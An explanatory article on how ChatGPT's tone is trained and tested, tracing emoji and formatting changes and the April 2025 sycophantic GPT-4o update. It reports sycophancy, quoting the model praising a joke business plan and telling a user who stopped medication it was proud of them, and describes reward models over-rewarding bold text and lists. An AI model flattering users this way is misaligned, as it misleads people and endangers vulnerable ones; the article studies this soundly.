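# Emoji, warmth and personality changes in ChatGPT, and how users reacted (2024–2026)

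## How ChatGPT's manner is trained, tested and changed

Since launching ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI has changed the chatbot's default personality many times by replacing or adjusting the model behind it. The default personality is the tone and formatting ChatGPT uses when a user has changed no settings. Between 2024 and 2026, users objected to these changes for opposite reasons. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. By August 15, the company was making the next default model, GPT-5, warmer because users had found it "too reserved and professional", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Either OpenAI went too far each time, or different users were complaining. Telling which is true requires some understanding of how a chatbot gets its manner.

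### Training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days after the April withdrawal, describes the company's procedure, which starts with a pre-trained base model. This is a network that has learned to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing. It has no settled manner and follows the style of whatever text it is given, such as a legal brief or a forum quarrel.

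In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model many prompts paired with ideal responses and adjust it until it produces similar ones. A recognizable manner first appears at this stage. If the ideal responses open with a friendly sentence and then break into bullet points, the model picks up both habits. People write some of these responses and existing models write others, so an older model's habits can in principle pass to a newer one.

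The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, and each response gets one or more scores, called reward signals. These often come from a reward model, a second model that has learned from human choices between pairs of answers. Over many rounds, training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. OpenAI says it tries to measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. It has not published how much weight it gives to each.

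Those weights matter a good deal for tone, as a toy calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the total score is a weighted average of two signals, correctness and user liking. A plain answer scores 0.90 for correctness and 0.60 for liking, while a flattering answer that glosses over a problem scores 0.85 and 0.80. If liking carries 10% of the weight, the plain answer scores higher, 0.87 to 0.845. If liking carries 30%, the flattering one does, 0.835 to 0.81. The two tie at 20%. Changing a weight can therefore favor flattery even if nobody intended it. And where two answers are equally correct, which must be common in everyday chat, even a tiny weight on liking decides between them.

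OpenAI builds updates in a way that makes such shifts easy to miss. By May 2025 it had released five major updates to GPT-4o, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff test many small training adjustments separately, then combine them in one model. A new training signal weakens the influence of the existing ones, even if it looked harmless when tested alone, and OpenAI believes something like this happened in April 2025.

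### Checks before release

A candidate model then goes through four kinds of check, and each has its own blind spot.

Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts, without any users. OpenAI has sets for math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Staff can use them to compare two versions on identical questions. But they can only catch faults that somebody thought to test for, and tone is hard to test. When OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in August 2024 that users tended to prefer, it said in its *Model Release Notes* that it could not explain exactly how the responses differed, and that measuring such changes was an open research problem. In March 2026 the company was still warning that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks".

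In the second check, experienced model designers talk with the new model and judge how it feels, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks". This is the most open-ended of the four tests, since a tester can notice that something is off before anyone has named the problem. But the testers are few, and they are unusual users because they know the Model Spec well and are paid to look for faults, whereas an ordinary user might be asking for advice about a divorce. Their judgments are also impressions, which are hard to weigh against good numerical results.

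Safety evaluations have had more formal power because a bad result can block a release. As of May 2025, they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user and the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Further tests check whether the most capable models would help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and "red teams" try to make those models misbehave. OpenAI also measured hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but mainly to track progress. An answer that praises a hopeless business plan would pass most of these tests because it involves no malicious user or dangerous information.

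Only one of the four checks, the small A/B test, involves the public. OpenAI gives the new version to a small share of users and looks at aggregate data on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. This data is good evidence of what people like when they read it, but poor evidence of whether the answer deserved their approval. A short test will also detect little of how weeks with an overly agreeable adviser affect someone. Averages hide disagreement too. If 60 of 100 testers mildly prefer a chattier version and the other 40 find it grating, the chattier version wins and becomes the default for all 100.

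When thumbs data is also used as a reward signal, the model is trained to earn thumbs-up clicks and then tested partly by counting them, so the test is no longer much of an independent check on the training. OpenAI released the flattering April 2025 update based on good A/B results, and afterward promised that personality problems could block a launch.

### Retraining, system prompts and settings

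OpenAI can change ChatGPT's tone by retraining the model, by editing its system prompt, or by letting users adjust it for themselves.

Retraining means another round of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It changes ChatGPT's manner most deeply, because the new manner becomes part of the model, but it is slow and its side effects are hard to predict. The same round of training may also change how the model handles code, memory or bad news.

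A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions placed before the conversation. Editing it leaves the model itself alone, and is much quicker. The April 2025 withdrawal gives a rough comparison. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to blunt the worst of the flattery, then began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took around 24 hours even though that model already existed. On January 22, 2026 the company used a system prompt update to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. ("Instant" models answer quickly, while "Thinking" models reason for longer first.)

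Changing written instructions is quick, but models do not follow them consistently. Study mode, a tutoring feature that OpenAI added in July 2025, ran on custom system instructions, and OpenAI warned of inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations. It planned to train the behavior into its main models once it had learned what worked.

Outsiders often cannot tell which method OpenAI has used. In many entries in its notes, OpenAI mentions only an "update" that improves "response style". A change in tone that appears overnight might come from a new model or from one reworded paragraph.

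Settings change ChatGPT's manner for only one account. A user can write custom instructions, pick a preset (a ready-made personality, available since August 2025) or, since December 2025, turn particular traits up or down. Users who never open the settings menu still get the default, which is why arguments about it have been so heated.

### Formatting, warmth, sycophancy and length

When people call ChatGPT "too much" or "cold", they may be talking about the formatting, warmth, sycophancy or length of its answers. Formatting is the visible layout: lists, headings, bold type and emoji. Warmth is friendly, caring or encouraging language, which need not involve agreeing with the user. Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating the user beyond what the facts support. These four overlap slightly (a heart emoji is formatting, but it also reads as warm), but each can change while the others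 stay about the same.

In a hypothetical case, someone asks ChatGPT whether to send a three-page cover letter for an office job. They believe the letter is finished, but it is too long.

| What changes | The answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain version) | Not yet. It runs to three pages, and most employers expect one. Cut the second page first. |
| Formatting | ❌ **Not yet.** 📄 **Problem:** three pages, and most employers expect one. ✂️ **Fix:** cut the second page first. |
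| Warmth | Not yet, and I know that's annoying to hear. It runs to three pages, and most employers expect one. Cut the second page first. Good luck! |
| Sycophancy | Yes. Your judgment is correct. Three pages is the right length for this job, and nothing needs cutting. |
| Length | Not yet. It runs to three pages, and most employers expect one. A recruiter with a hundred letters to read may stop after the first few paragraphs. Your second page mostly repeats the work history in your résumé, so cut that page first. Then shorten the opening, which takes five sentences to name the job you want. |

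The sycophantic answer has no warmth in it at all. The warm one still tells the writer not to send the letter.

OpenAI made a similar distinction in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 friendlier. It described warmth as small acknowledgements, such as "Good question" or "Great start", or a brief recognition of the user's circumstances. It defined sycophancy as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere", a narrower definition than in May, when it had also included validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. The wider definition is more useful because the bad advice about the cover letter contains hardly any flattery, so a definition based on insincere praise would not cover it. Even "Good question", which is warm when the question is good, can be excessive, since a model that says it in response to every question is praising some people more than the facts support.

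The four can vary separately, but they often seem to appear together, probably in part because of the thumbs button. A click scores the whole answer, so a thumbs-up for a friendly, bulleted, correct reply rewards the friendliness and the bullets too, even though the user may have cared only that it was correct. Across millions of clicks, these accidental associations should partly average out. Associations will remain between things people really do tend to approve of together, such as encouragement and agreement.

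In December 2025, OpenAI added controls that let users adjust ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji separately. None of them adjusts sycophancy, which OpenAI's Model Spec discourages for everyone.

### The releases, May 2024 to November 2026

The table lists the models that shaped ChatGPT's manner in this period, with their main updates. Most dates come from OpenAI's two sets of English release notes, but the April date for GPT-5.5 comes from the Urdu edition, *ChatGPT — ریلیز نوٹس*. By 2026 ChatGPT had separate areas for conversation (Chat), longer tasks (Work) and programming (Codex), and new models did not always reach them at the same time. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that GPT-6.2 came to Work and Codex on November 17. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, reports that a version tuned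 for Chat followed about a week later. Astra, Sol and Luna are variants within a model generation.

| Model | First release in ChatGPT | Later dates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | Updates: August 12, September 3 and November 20, 2024; January 29, March 27 and April 25, 2025. Reversal of the April update: April 28–29, 2025. Return to the menu for all paid users: August 12, 2025. Retirement: February 13, 2026 |
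| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 (Pro plan) | Retirement: June 26, 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Updates: August 15 and October 3, 2025. Retirement: February 13, 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | November 12, 2025 | Retirement: March 11, 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant and Thinking | December 11, 2025 | Updates to Instant: January 22 and February 10, 2026. Retirement: June 12, 2026 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | March 3, 2026 | Update: March 16, 2026 |
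| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 5, 2026 | |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | Instant version, as the new default: May 5, 2026. Updates to Instant: May 28 and June 24, 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 (paid plans) | Update, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the coming default for free users: August 6, 2026 |
| GPT-6 | September 3, 2026 (Astra, for selected organizations) | Sol and Luna in Chat: from October 7, 2026 |
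| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 17, 2026 (Work and Codex) | Sol in Chat: about November 24, 2026 |

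## May 2024 to March 2025: lists, headings and emoji

Some people were already tired of bullet points when GPT-4o came out in May 2024. In an interview from that month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked John Schulman, who led post-training at OpenAI (the stages that turn a base model into a chatbot), why all chatbots sounded alike, with their use of "delve" and bullet points. Schulman thought it was partly because people like the style. "People do like bullet points," he said, as well as structured responses and big dumps of information. But he could not tell how much of the style reflected what people really wanted and how much was a quirk of the training.

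One quirk he had in mind was that OpenAI tended to train on one message at a time, so a short answer that invites a follow-up question looks incomplete beside one that covers every possibility. Another was that people hired by AI companies to label data may paste the task into a chatbot and submit its output, so one model's habits can end up in another's training data.

### What OpenAI announced

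OpenAI updated GPT-4o five times between August 2024 and March 2025, and its release notes are the only official record of how the formatting changed. For the August 12 update, OpenAI could not describe how the new version differed. It gave only its general methods, which were adding good data, removing bad data, and trying new research methods based on user feedback and offline evaluations. It had concluded from experiments and comments that users tended to prefer the new version, so their approval helped to select the update, but OpenAI did not say whether the preferred answers had more lists.

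The September 3 note covers uploaded files and memory. On November 20, OpenAI promised paying users writing that was "more natural, audience-aware" and more readable. OpenAI did not mention lists or headings either time.

Emoji first appear in the note of January 29, 2025, listed last, after newer knowledge, better reading of images, and stronger math and science. Under the heading "Increased emoji usage", OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o was now "a bit more enthusiastic" with emoji, perhaps especially when the user typed them too, and asked users what they thought. It gave no reason for the change. Neowin's *OpenAI improves STEM answers in updated GPT-4o model and increases emoji use* said the emoji were strategically placed to make answers more colorful and engaging, which was the news site's own explanation.

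Eight weeks later, on March 27, OpenAI reversed direction, describing the new GPT-4o as slightly more concise, with "fewer markdown hierarchies and emojis". It said it was curious whether users would agree that the answers were easier to read. (Markdown is a set of plain-text marks, such as double asterisks for bold, that ChatGPT's app displays as formatting. A hierarchy is an arrangement of headings, subheadings and nested lists.) OpenAI's Twitter announcement was shorter, with four bullet points ending in "Fewer emojis 🙃". Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted all four and found the announcement a frustrating way to introduce a new model.

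OpenAI published no counts for either change. "A bit more" in January could mean one extra emoji per answer or ten.

### Complaints on the forum

Users' posts give some idea of how heavy the formatting could get. Within days of the January update, a user of OpenAI's developer forum started a thread titled *Was anyone else's experience with GPT4o completely ruined after recent Update?* (2025). The user wrote fiction with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up with a user's own instructions and files. They said that since the update it had been italicizing, bolding and capitalizing far too much, even though they had instructed it not to. It also broke its prose into fragments, often with one short sentence to a paragraph.

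Others in the thread had the same trouble. One counted 43 emoji in a reply, asked for it again, and got 56. Another asked for help with an email and got a draft full of bold text and icons. A copywriter found the answers short, lifeless and covered in emoji. Another user had canceled a subscription. Several said that telling the model to stop worked for only a few messages or not at all.

These posts are good evidence that the model had changed. People working on unrelated projects described the same habits, and two of them noticed the same odd phrase, "emotionally constipated", in their separate chats. That would be a strange coincidence if each user's own instructions were the cause.

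The posts are much weaker evidence about how many people minded. The thread has only a couple of dozen posts, and its title asks for users whose experience was ruined, so contented users had little reason to reply. Many posts came from people writing fiction, for whom an emoji in the middle of a scene is plainly a defect, though it may be welcome in a birthday message. One poster said roughly that emoji make the bot friendlier and are tolerable in casual chat if used sparingly, but have no place in a story.

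The thread also cannot show what a typical answer looked like. Some posters were continuing long conversations, in which the model's earlier replies form part of the input for the next one. A reply full of bold text makes more bold text likely, and the first poster said the problem got progressively worse. The 56-emoji reply may be due in large part to the replies before it. Posters also blamed the update for stricter content filters and scrambled memories, but nothing in their accounts connects those faults to the formatting.

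Some users noticed that OpenAI had taken down the January release note and guessed that a reversal was coming. The note later reappeared, and OpenAI did not reduce ChatGPT's use of emoji until March.

When it did, the reaction on OpenAI's forum was mixed. One user was relieved, having found the January version so bad at following instructions that they had been looking at rival chatbots. Another asked for a switch to turn emoji on and off, "preferably off". OpenAI added an emoji setting in December 2025 that came close to this. But a user who had been writing a story with ChatGPT was upset that the style had changed overnight and wanted the previous day's version back, and someone else agreed in capital letters. Neither mentioned emoji, so they may have wanted something else about the old style back.

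### How formatting earns a higher score

Schulman's remark that people like bullet points suggests one way formatting could spread. If people choose formatted answers slightly more often than plain ones, the way a reward model learns from those choices can turn a mild preference into heavy use of formatting.

A standard reward model gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores is a prediction of which answer a person would choose. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

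P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Developers train the reward model by adjusting its scores until the predictions fit a large set of real choices.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a data set used to train many open reward models. It found that when only one of two answers had a list, annotators picked the one with the list 65.5% of the time. If a reward model could score answers only by whether they had a list, it would fit those choices best by giving every list a bonus of about 0.64 points, the gap that yields 65.5% in the formula. The answers with lists may have had better content, but the bonus fits the data either way. A chatbot trained with that reward model could then gain 0.64 points on any answer by adding a list, which is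 much easier than being right more often.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of this idea from the period in *From Lists to Emojis*. They collected answers that several open chatbots had written to real users' prompts, picked out those with a particular kind of formatting, and removed only that formatting. This gave them 200 pairs for each kind of formatting, with the same words in both versions. Seven models then judged the pairs. Six were open models of the kind researchers use to score answers, and the seventh was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which they often use as an automatic judge. A judge unaffected by formatting should favor the formatted version about 50% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

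| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |

Six of the seven judges preferred bold text, usually by a huge margin. The list column needs some caution, because the paper's breakdown into wins, ties and losses gives different totals for two models, 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr. No judge penalized lists in either set of figures.

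The judges differed on emoji. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with emoji in 73.5% of pairs and rated the rest as ties, while FsfairX chose the plain version in 85%. With 200 pairs, a result within about seven points of 50% could be chance, so ArmoRM's 55% doesn't show a clear preference. Zhang and colleagues attribute some of these differences to each model's training data. If they are right, a company's reward model could favor or penalize emoji depending on whose choices the company collected.

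Formatting could even outweigh content. Two chatbots correctly calculated the length of the shadow a 60-meter building casts when the sun is 22 degrees above the horizon, and GPT-4 favored the more rigorous response. When Zhang and colleagues bolded parts of the weaker response and changed nothing else, GPT-4 favored that one instead. This is one of two examples they chose to print, so it shows only that such reversals happen.

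They then tested how little biased data it takes to create a preference. They removed the examples containing bold text or lists from a public collection of about 71,600 pairs of answers and trained a reward model on the rest. It favored bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51%. They then added pairs in which the formatted answer always won. When bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or roughly 500 pairs, the reward model favored bold text 88% of the time. With the same share of list pairs, it favored lists 77.5% of the time, and with only 0.14%, or about 100 pairs, it still favored them 71.5% of the time.

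These numbers are striking, but the experiment made the bias easier to produce than it would be with real data, which is messier. The added pairs all pointed the same way, and the researchers had already removed any examples that might have pointed the other way. This part of the work also tested only bold and lists, so the often-repeated finding that less than 1% of the data is enough does not cover emoji.

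Finally, they trained a chatbot with a reward model biased toward both bold and lists. The chatbot initially used bold in 0.37% of its answers and lists in 27%. Training on a single fixed batch of scored answers raised bold to 4.2% and lists to 44.8%. When the chatbot instead went through several rounds of writing new answers and learning from the reward model's scores, bold reached 26.9% and lists 55.6%. Its results on math and coding tests barely changed. Repeated rounds have a larger effect because the chatbot produces more of whatever scored well in earlier rounds. OpenAI's reinforcement learning also uses repeated rounds of this kind.

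The same paper includes a comparison model that another team had trained from the same starting point, using a reward model that nobody had deliberately biased. It used bold in 41.5% of its answers, so ordinary preference data seems to be enough to make a model use bold often.

Developers can fix the fault, at least when they suspect a particular habit, such as using bold text, and write a rule for counting it. Deleting every example that contained the formatting removed 57% of the data and produced a worse reward model. Splitting the score into two parts, one for quality and one for the effect of bold and lists, worked far better. It brought the preferences for bold and lists close to 50% with little loss of accuracy.

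*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that an uncorrected reward model favored bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report the same two figures for their uncorrected model, so this is probably a reused baseline and should not count as a second confirmation. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (April 2026) still treats bold text and exclamation marks as biases to correct.

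### What people vote for

Most of those judges were machines. The best large source on human taste from this period is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Zhang and colleagues analyzed about 50,000 of its votes. The answers people chose averaged 192 words, against 160 for the ones they rejected, and more often contained bold text and lists. People did not share GPT-4's preference for emoji, although the paper's abstract describes both human and machine judges as biased toward formats that include emoji.

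Comparing winning and losing answers cannot separate the effect of lists from that of length, because long answers tend to have more lists. *Does style matter?* (August 2024), by LMSYS, the group behind the site, estimated the effect of each feature while holding the other features and the identity of the models constant. Length mattered most by far, with a coefficient of 0.249, so each extra unit on LMSYS's scale would turn an even contest into about 56 to 44. The coefficients were 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text, each worth less than one percentage point in an even contest. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists is therefore a preference for long answers, or for the thoroughness that often comes with them.

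The version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT ranked first on the site, and it stayed first after LMSYS corrected for length and formatting. Its lead may have shrunk, but length and formatting do not explain why it ranked first. The smaller GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh after the correction, so its higher rank did depend on style.

Emoji weren't included until April 2025, when Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone to the same calculation in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. The coefficient for emoji was close to zero (−0.0039). A very positive tone had a small positive effect (0.0285) and a neutral tone a small negative one (−0.0258). In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. People seem to have preferred cheerful answers, and emoji made almost no difference once tone was accounted for. Emoji might still help indirectly if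 they make an answer seem more cheerful.

An average of zero can also occur when some people enjoy emoji and others can't stand them, and the two forum threads suggest disagreement more than indifference. These votes also don't measure what it is like to use one chatbot every day. A rocket emoji at the top of an answer may be charming the first time but less so after many repetitions, which Arena voters mostly don't see.

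GPT-4o used fewer emoji and less markdown after the March 2025 update, but it still went straight to second place in the site's voter rankings, behind Google's Gemini 2.5, as Willison noted on the day of release. The ranking cannot be credited to tidier formatting, because OpenAI had also improved the model's coding and handling of detailed instructions, and later tests showed that this version flattered users.

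Both LMSYS and Chen and colleagues warn that they only observed votes, and that longer or more positive answers may simply have been better. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They took 100 short questions from the Arena, had a model write each answer with and without a list, and asked three people to judge each pair. The reward models favored the list 89.5% of the time and disagreed with most of the judges in about 15% of cases, so people must have favored the list in roughly three-quarters of the pairs or more. The study covers five habits, including wordiness and jargon, and the reward models were closest to people on lists.

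That somewhat revises the account in *From Lists to Emojis*. A reward model that scores lists higher exaggerates a preference people do have, at least when the question is short and the answer divides naturally into items. But people don't prefer lists in every case. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, includes a test made entirely of Arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer than its rival and had at least as much markdown. A reward model with a fixed bonus for length and lists will get many of those wrong.

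### Why the emoji increased

Training on user approval could plausibly explain ChatGPT's emoji, since OpenAI considers what users like when it sets reward signals. But the release notes do not make this connection, and the research supports the explanation better for long, structured answers than for emoji, which human voters did not reward on average.

Thumbs-up ratings are also unlikely to explain the January change. Willison took OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update to mean that the company had only then begun using thumbs data to influence the model in this way. If so, it began too late to have caused the change in January.

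Other causes fit about as well. OpenAI may have wanted more emoji. Schulman had said in 2024 that the company was trying to make ChatGPT's writing "more lively and fun", and in the January note OpenAI presented the emoji as a feature and asked for opinions on it. An instruction to match the user's style would explain why the model used more emoji with people who typed them. The habit could also have come from other models. GPT-4 Turbo never chose the plain version in Zhang and colleagues' emoji test, so a company that used a similar model to select training answers would get more emoji even if no user asked for them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this in January 2025.

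OpenAI could probably find out what caused the emoji. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traced a different habit, the frequent use of goblins in metaphors, to incentives in the company's training. OpenAI's release notes give no such explanation for the emoji.

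## April 2025: the flattering update and its withdrawal

Users were complaining about ChatGPT's flattery a week before the update that made it notorious. On April 18, 2025, Craig Weiss wrote on X that ChatGPT was "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met" (reprinted in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman*). Four days later, *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) described Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes about a chatbot that was relentlessly chipper and would not push back on people's worst ideas. These users had the March 27 version, which used fewer emoji, and OpenAI was about to replace it with one that flattered people more.

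### From rollout to withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the new GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI promised better handling of memories, stronger problem-solving in science and math, and "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

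When another user said GPT-4o had been feeling like a yes-man, Altman replied, "yeah it glazes too much" ("glaze" is slang for praising someone excessively), and promised a fix. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025) dates that reply to April 25, the day the rollout finished, so the complaint may have been partly about the March version.

Over the weekend, people posted many screenshots on social media. Know Your Meme's *GPT-4o Glazing Users* (2025) records one from April 26 in which ChatGPT called a user "Dude" and said they were "1000% right". It received more than 26,000 upvotes on Reddit in two days. On April 27, someone confronted ChatGPT about its flattery, and it replied that noticing the problem showed "a higher level of self-awareness than most".

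Another Reddit user asked about a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick", and ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, describes a more worrying case, in which a user who said they had stopped taking their medication reported that ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey."

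People shared these examples because they were outrageous, and some had deliberately provoked such replies. The business idea was a joke, and VentureBeat mentions another user who pretended to have paranoid delusions. OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case. The screenshots therefore show how bad the model could get, but not how it usually behaved.

*OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) may be a better guide to ordinary use. Goldman, a reporter at Fortune, had asked for feedback on ideas for an outline, and ChatGPT called the material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". She admitted that the praise felt good until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. If she had rated the first of those answers immediately, she might well have clicked thumbs-up.

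OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he said they also had some very good parts. Staff edited the system prompt late that night.

For a few days, the system message seemed to explain the whole problem. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found "an antidote". Pliny the Liberator, a hacker who tricks chatbots into revealing their hidden instructions, had obtained the old and new messages, and Willison (2025) published a comparison. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with instructions to "engage warmly yet honestly" and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

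OpenAI later confirmed that the sentence was not the cause, as Willison noted in an update, and other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new wording temporarily restrained a model whose training had gone wrong.

OpenAI started restoring the previous model on Monday, April 28. On Tuesday, Altman said that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would "hopefully" have it later that day (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*).

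OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that night. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The post was short and gave no details of the training. OpenAI published a much fuller account on Friday, May 2.

### How thumbs data could tip the balance

According to the second explanation, the April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The company did not say what the primary signal measures.

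Another example with invented numbers shows where the balance tips. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total is again a weighted average. If *w* is the weight on thumbs, then:

- candid answer = 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- flattering answer = 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

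| Weight on thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| One third | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

At 0.3, training pushes the model toward candor, but at 0.4 every round pushes it toward flattery. The two answers' scores barely change, but the model learns the opposite habit. Real training covers a huge variety of prompts, each with its own tipping point, so the change would be less abrupt than in the table.

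Adding the thumbs signal could have weakened the primary signal's influence even if OpenAI didn't deliberately turn the primary signal down. For example, if the primary signal has a strength of 1 and the company adds thumbs at 0.5, thumbs make up 0.5 out of 1.5, or one third of the total, which is the tipping point.

By the same arithmetic, two changes could pass separate tests and fail together. Suppose two new signals each have a strength of 0.3 and score the answers as thumbs do. Either alone makes up about 23% of the total, and the candid answer scores higher. Together they make up 37.5%, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.7125 to 0.6875. The changes to memory and data may not have been reward signals, so this example illustrates OpenAI's claim but doesn't reconstruct what happened.

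One reason thumbs ratings favor flattery is that users often have a stake in what they ask about. Lambert (2025), who writes about how companies train language models, quotes John Schulman in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A user may have spent months on a business plan, while a hired rater who reads it has no stake in it. Lambert also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. People click thumbs-down in frustration, but they may often click thumbs-up because an answer made them feel good.

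Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these clicks. That would be unusual, since reward models normally learn from choices between two answers to the same prompt. A thumbs click rates a single answer, so it doesn't show whether the user thought the answer was good or was just pleased by good news.

He suspects the resulting reward model was too easy to over-optimize, meaning that the chatbot could raise its score without becoming more useful. He writes that when there are several rewards, reinforcement learning will always optimize for the simplest one. That isn't always true, since the candid answer in the example above still wins at 0.3, but praise is certainly easier to learn than sound business advice.

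OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made ChatGPT more sycophantic, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Lambert points out that such effects are very hard to test, because a company would have to invent test users with the full range of normal histories.

OpenAI's two explanations leave it unclear whether thumbs feedback was used to train earlier versions. In the second, OpenAI described the thumbs signal as an addition made in this update, which would make it too recent to explain the January emoji. But in the first, it described teaching its models with thumbs feedback as if this were routine. It may have used the data less directly in earlier versions. If so, user approval could also have contributed to the flattery in the March version, and even to the January emoji.

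### Why OpenAI released it anyway

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes the release from inside the company. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous.

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each in a slightly different way. They picked the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety and A/B tested those with some users. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

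Picking the winner this way can itself favor flattery. If the candidates differ in how much they flatter and users like being flattered, the most flattering one has an advantage, apart from any effect on the quality of its advice.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH a vibe check. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

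OpenAI gave a milder account. It said that some expert testers felt the model's behavior was "slightly off", but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, as some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. This doesn't quite match the employees' account, since testers who complained about excessive validation were complaining about sycophancy, whatever they called it. Perhaps the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results, or perhaps OpenAI understated the warning in its account, which it wrote within a week of the withdrawal. Three employees described the channel, which makes their account more credible, although they spoke months later.

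According to both accounts, OpenAI then gave its good numbers more weight than its testers' unease and released the update.

None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, so the numbers were incomplete. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Nolan quotes a passage saying that the assistant should be more like a "firm sounding board" than "a sponge that doles out praise", but OpenAI had not turned that passage into a test that new models had to pass. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as mirroring (copying the user's tone or views) and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

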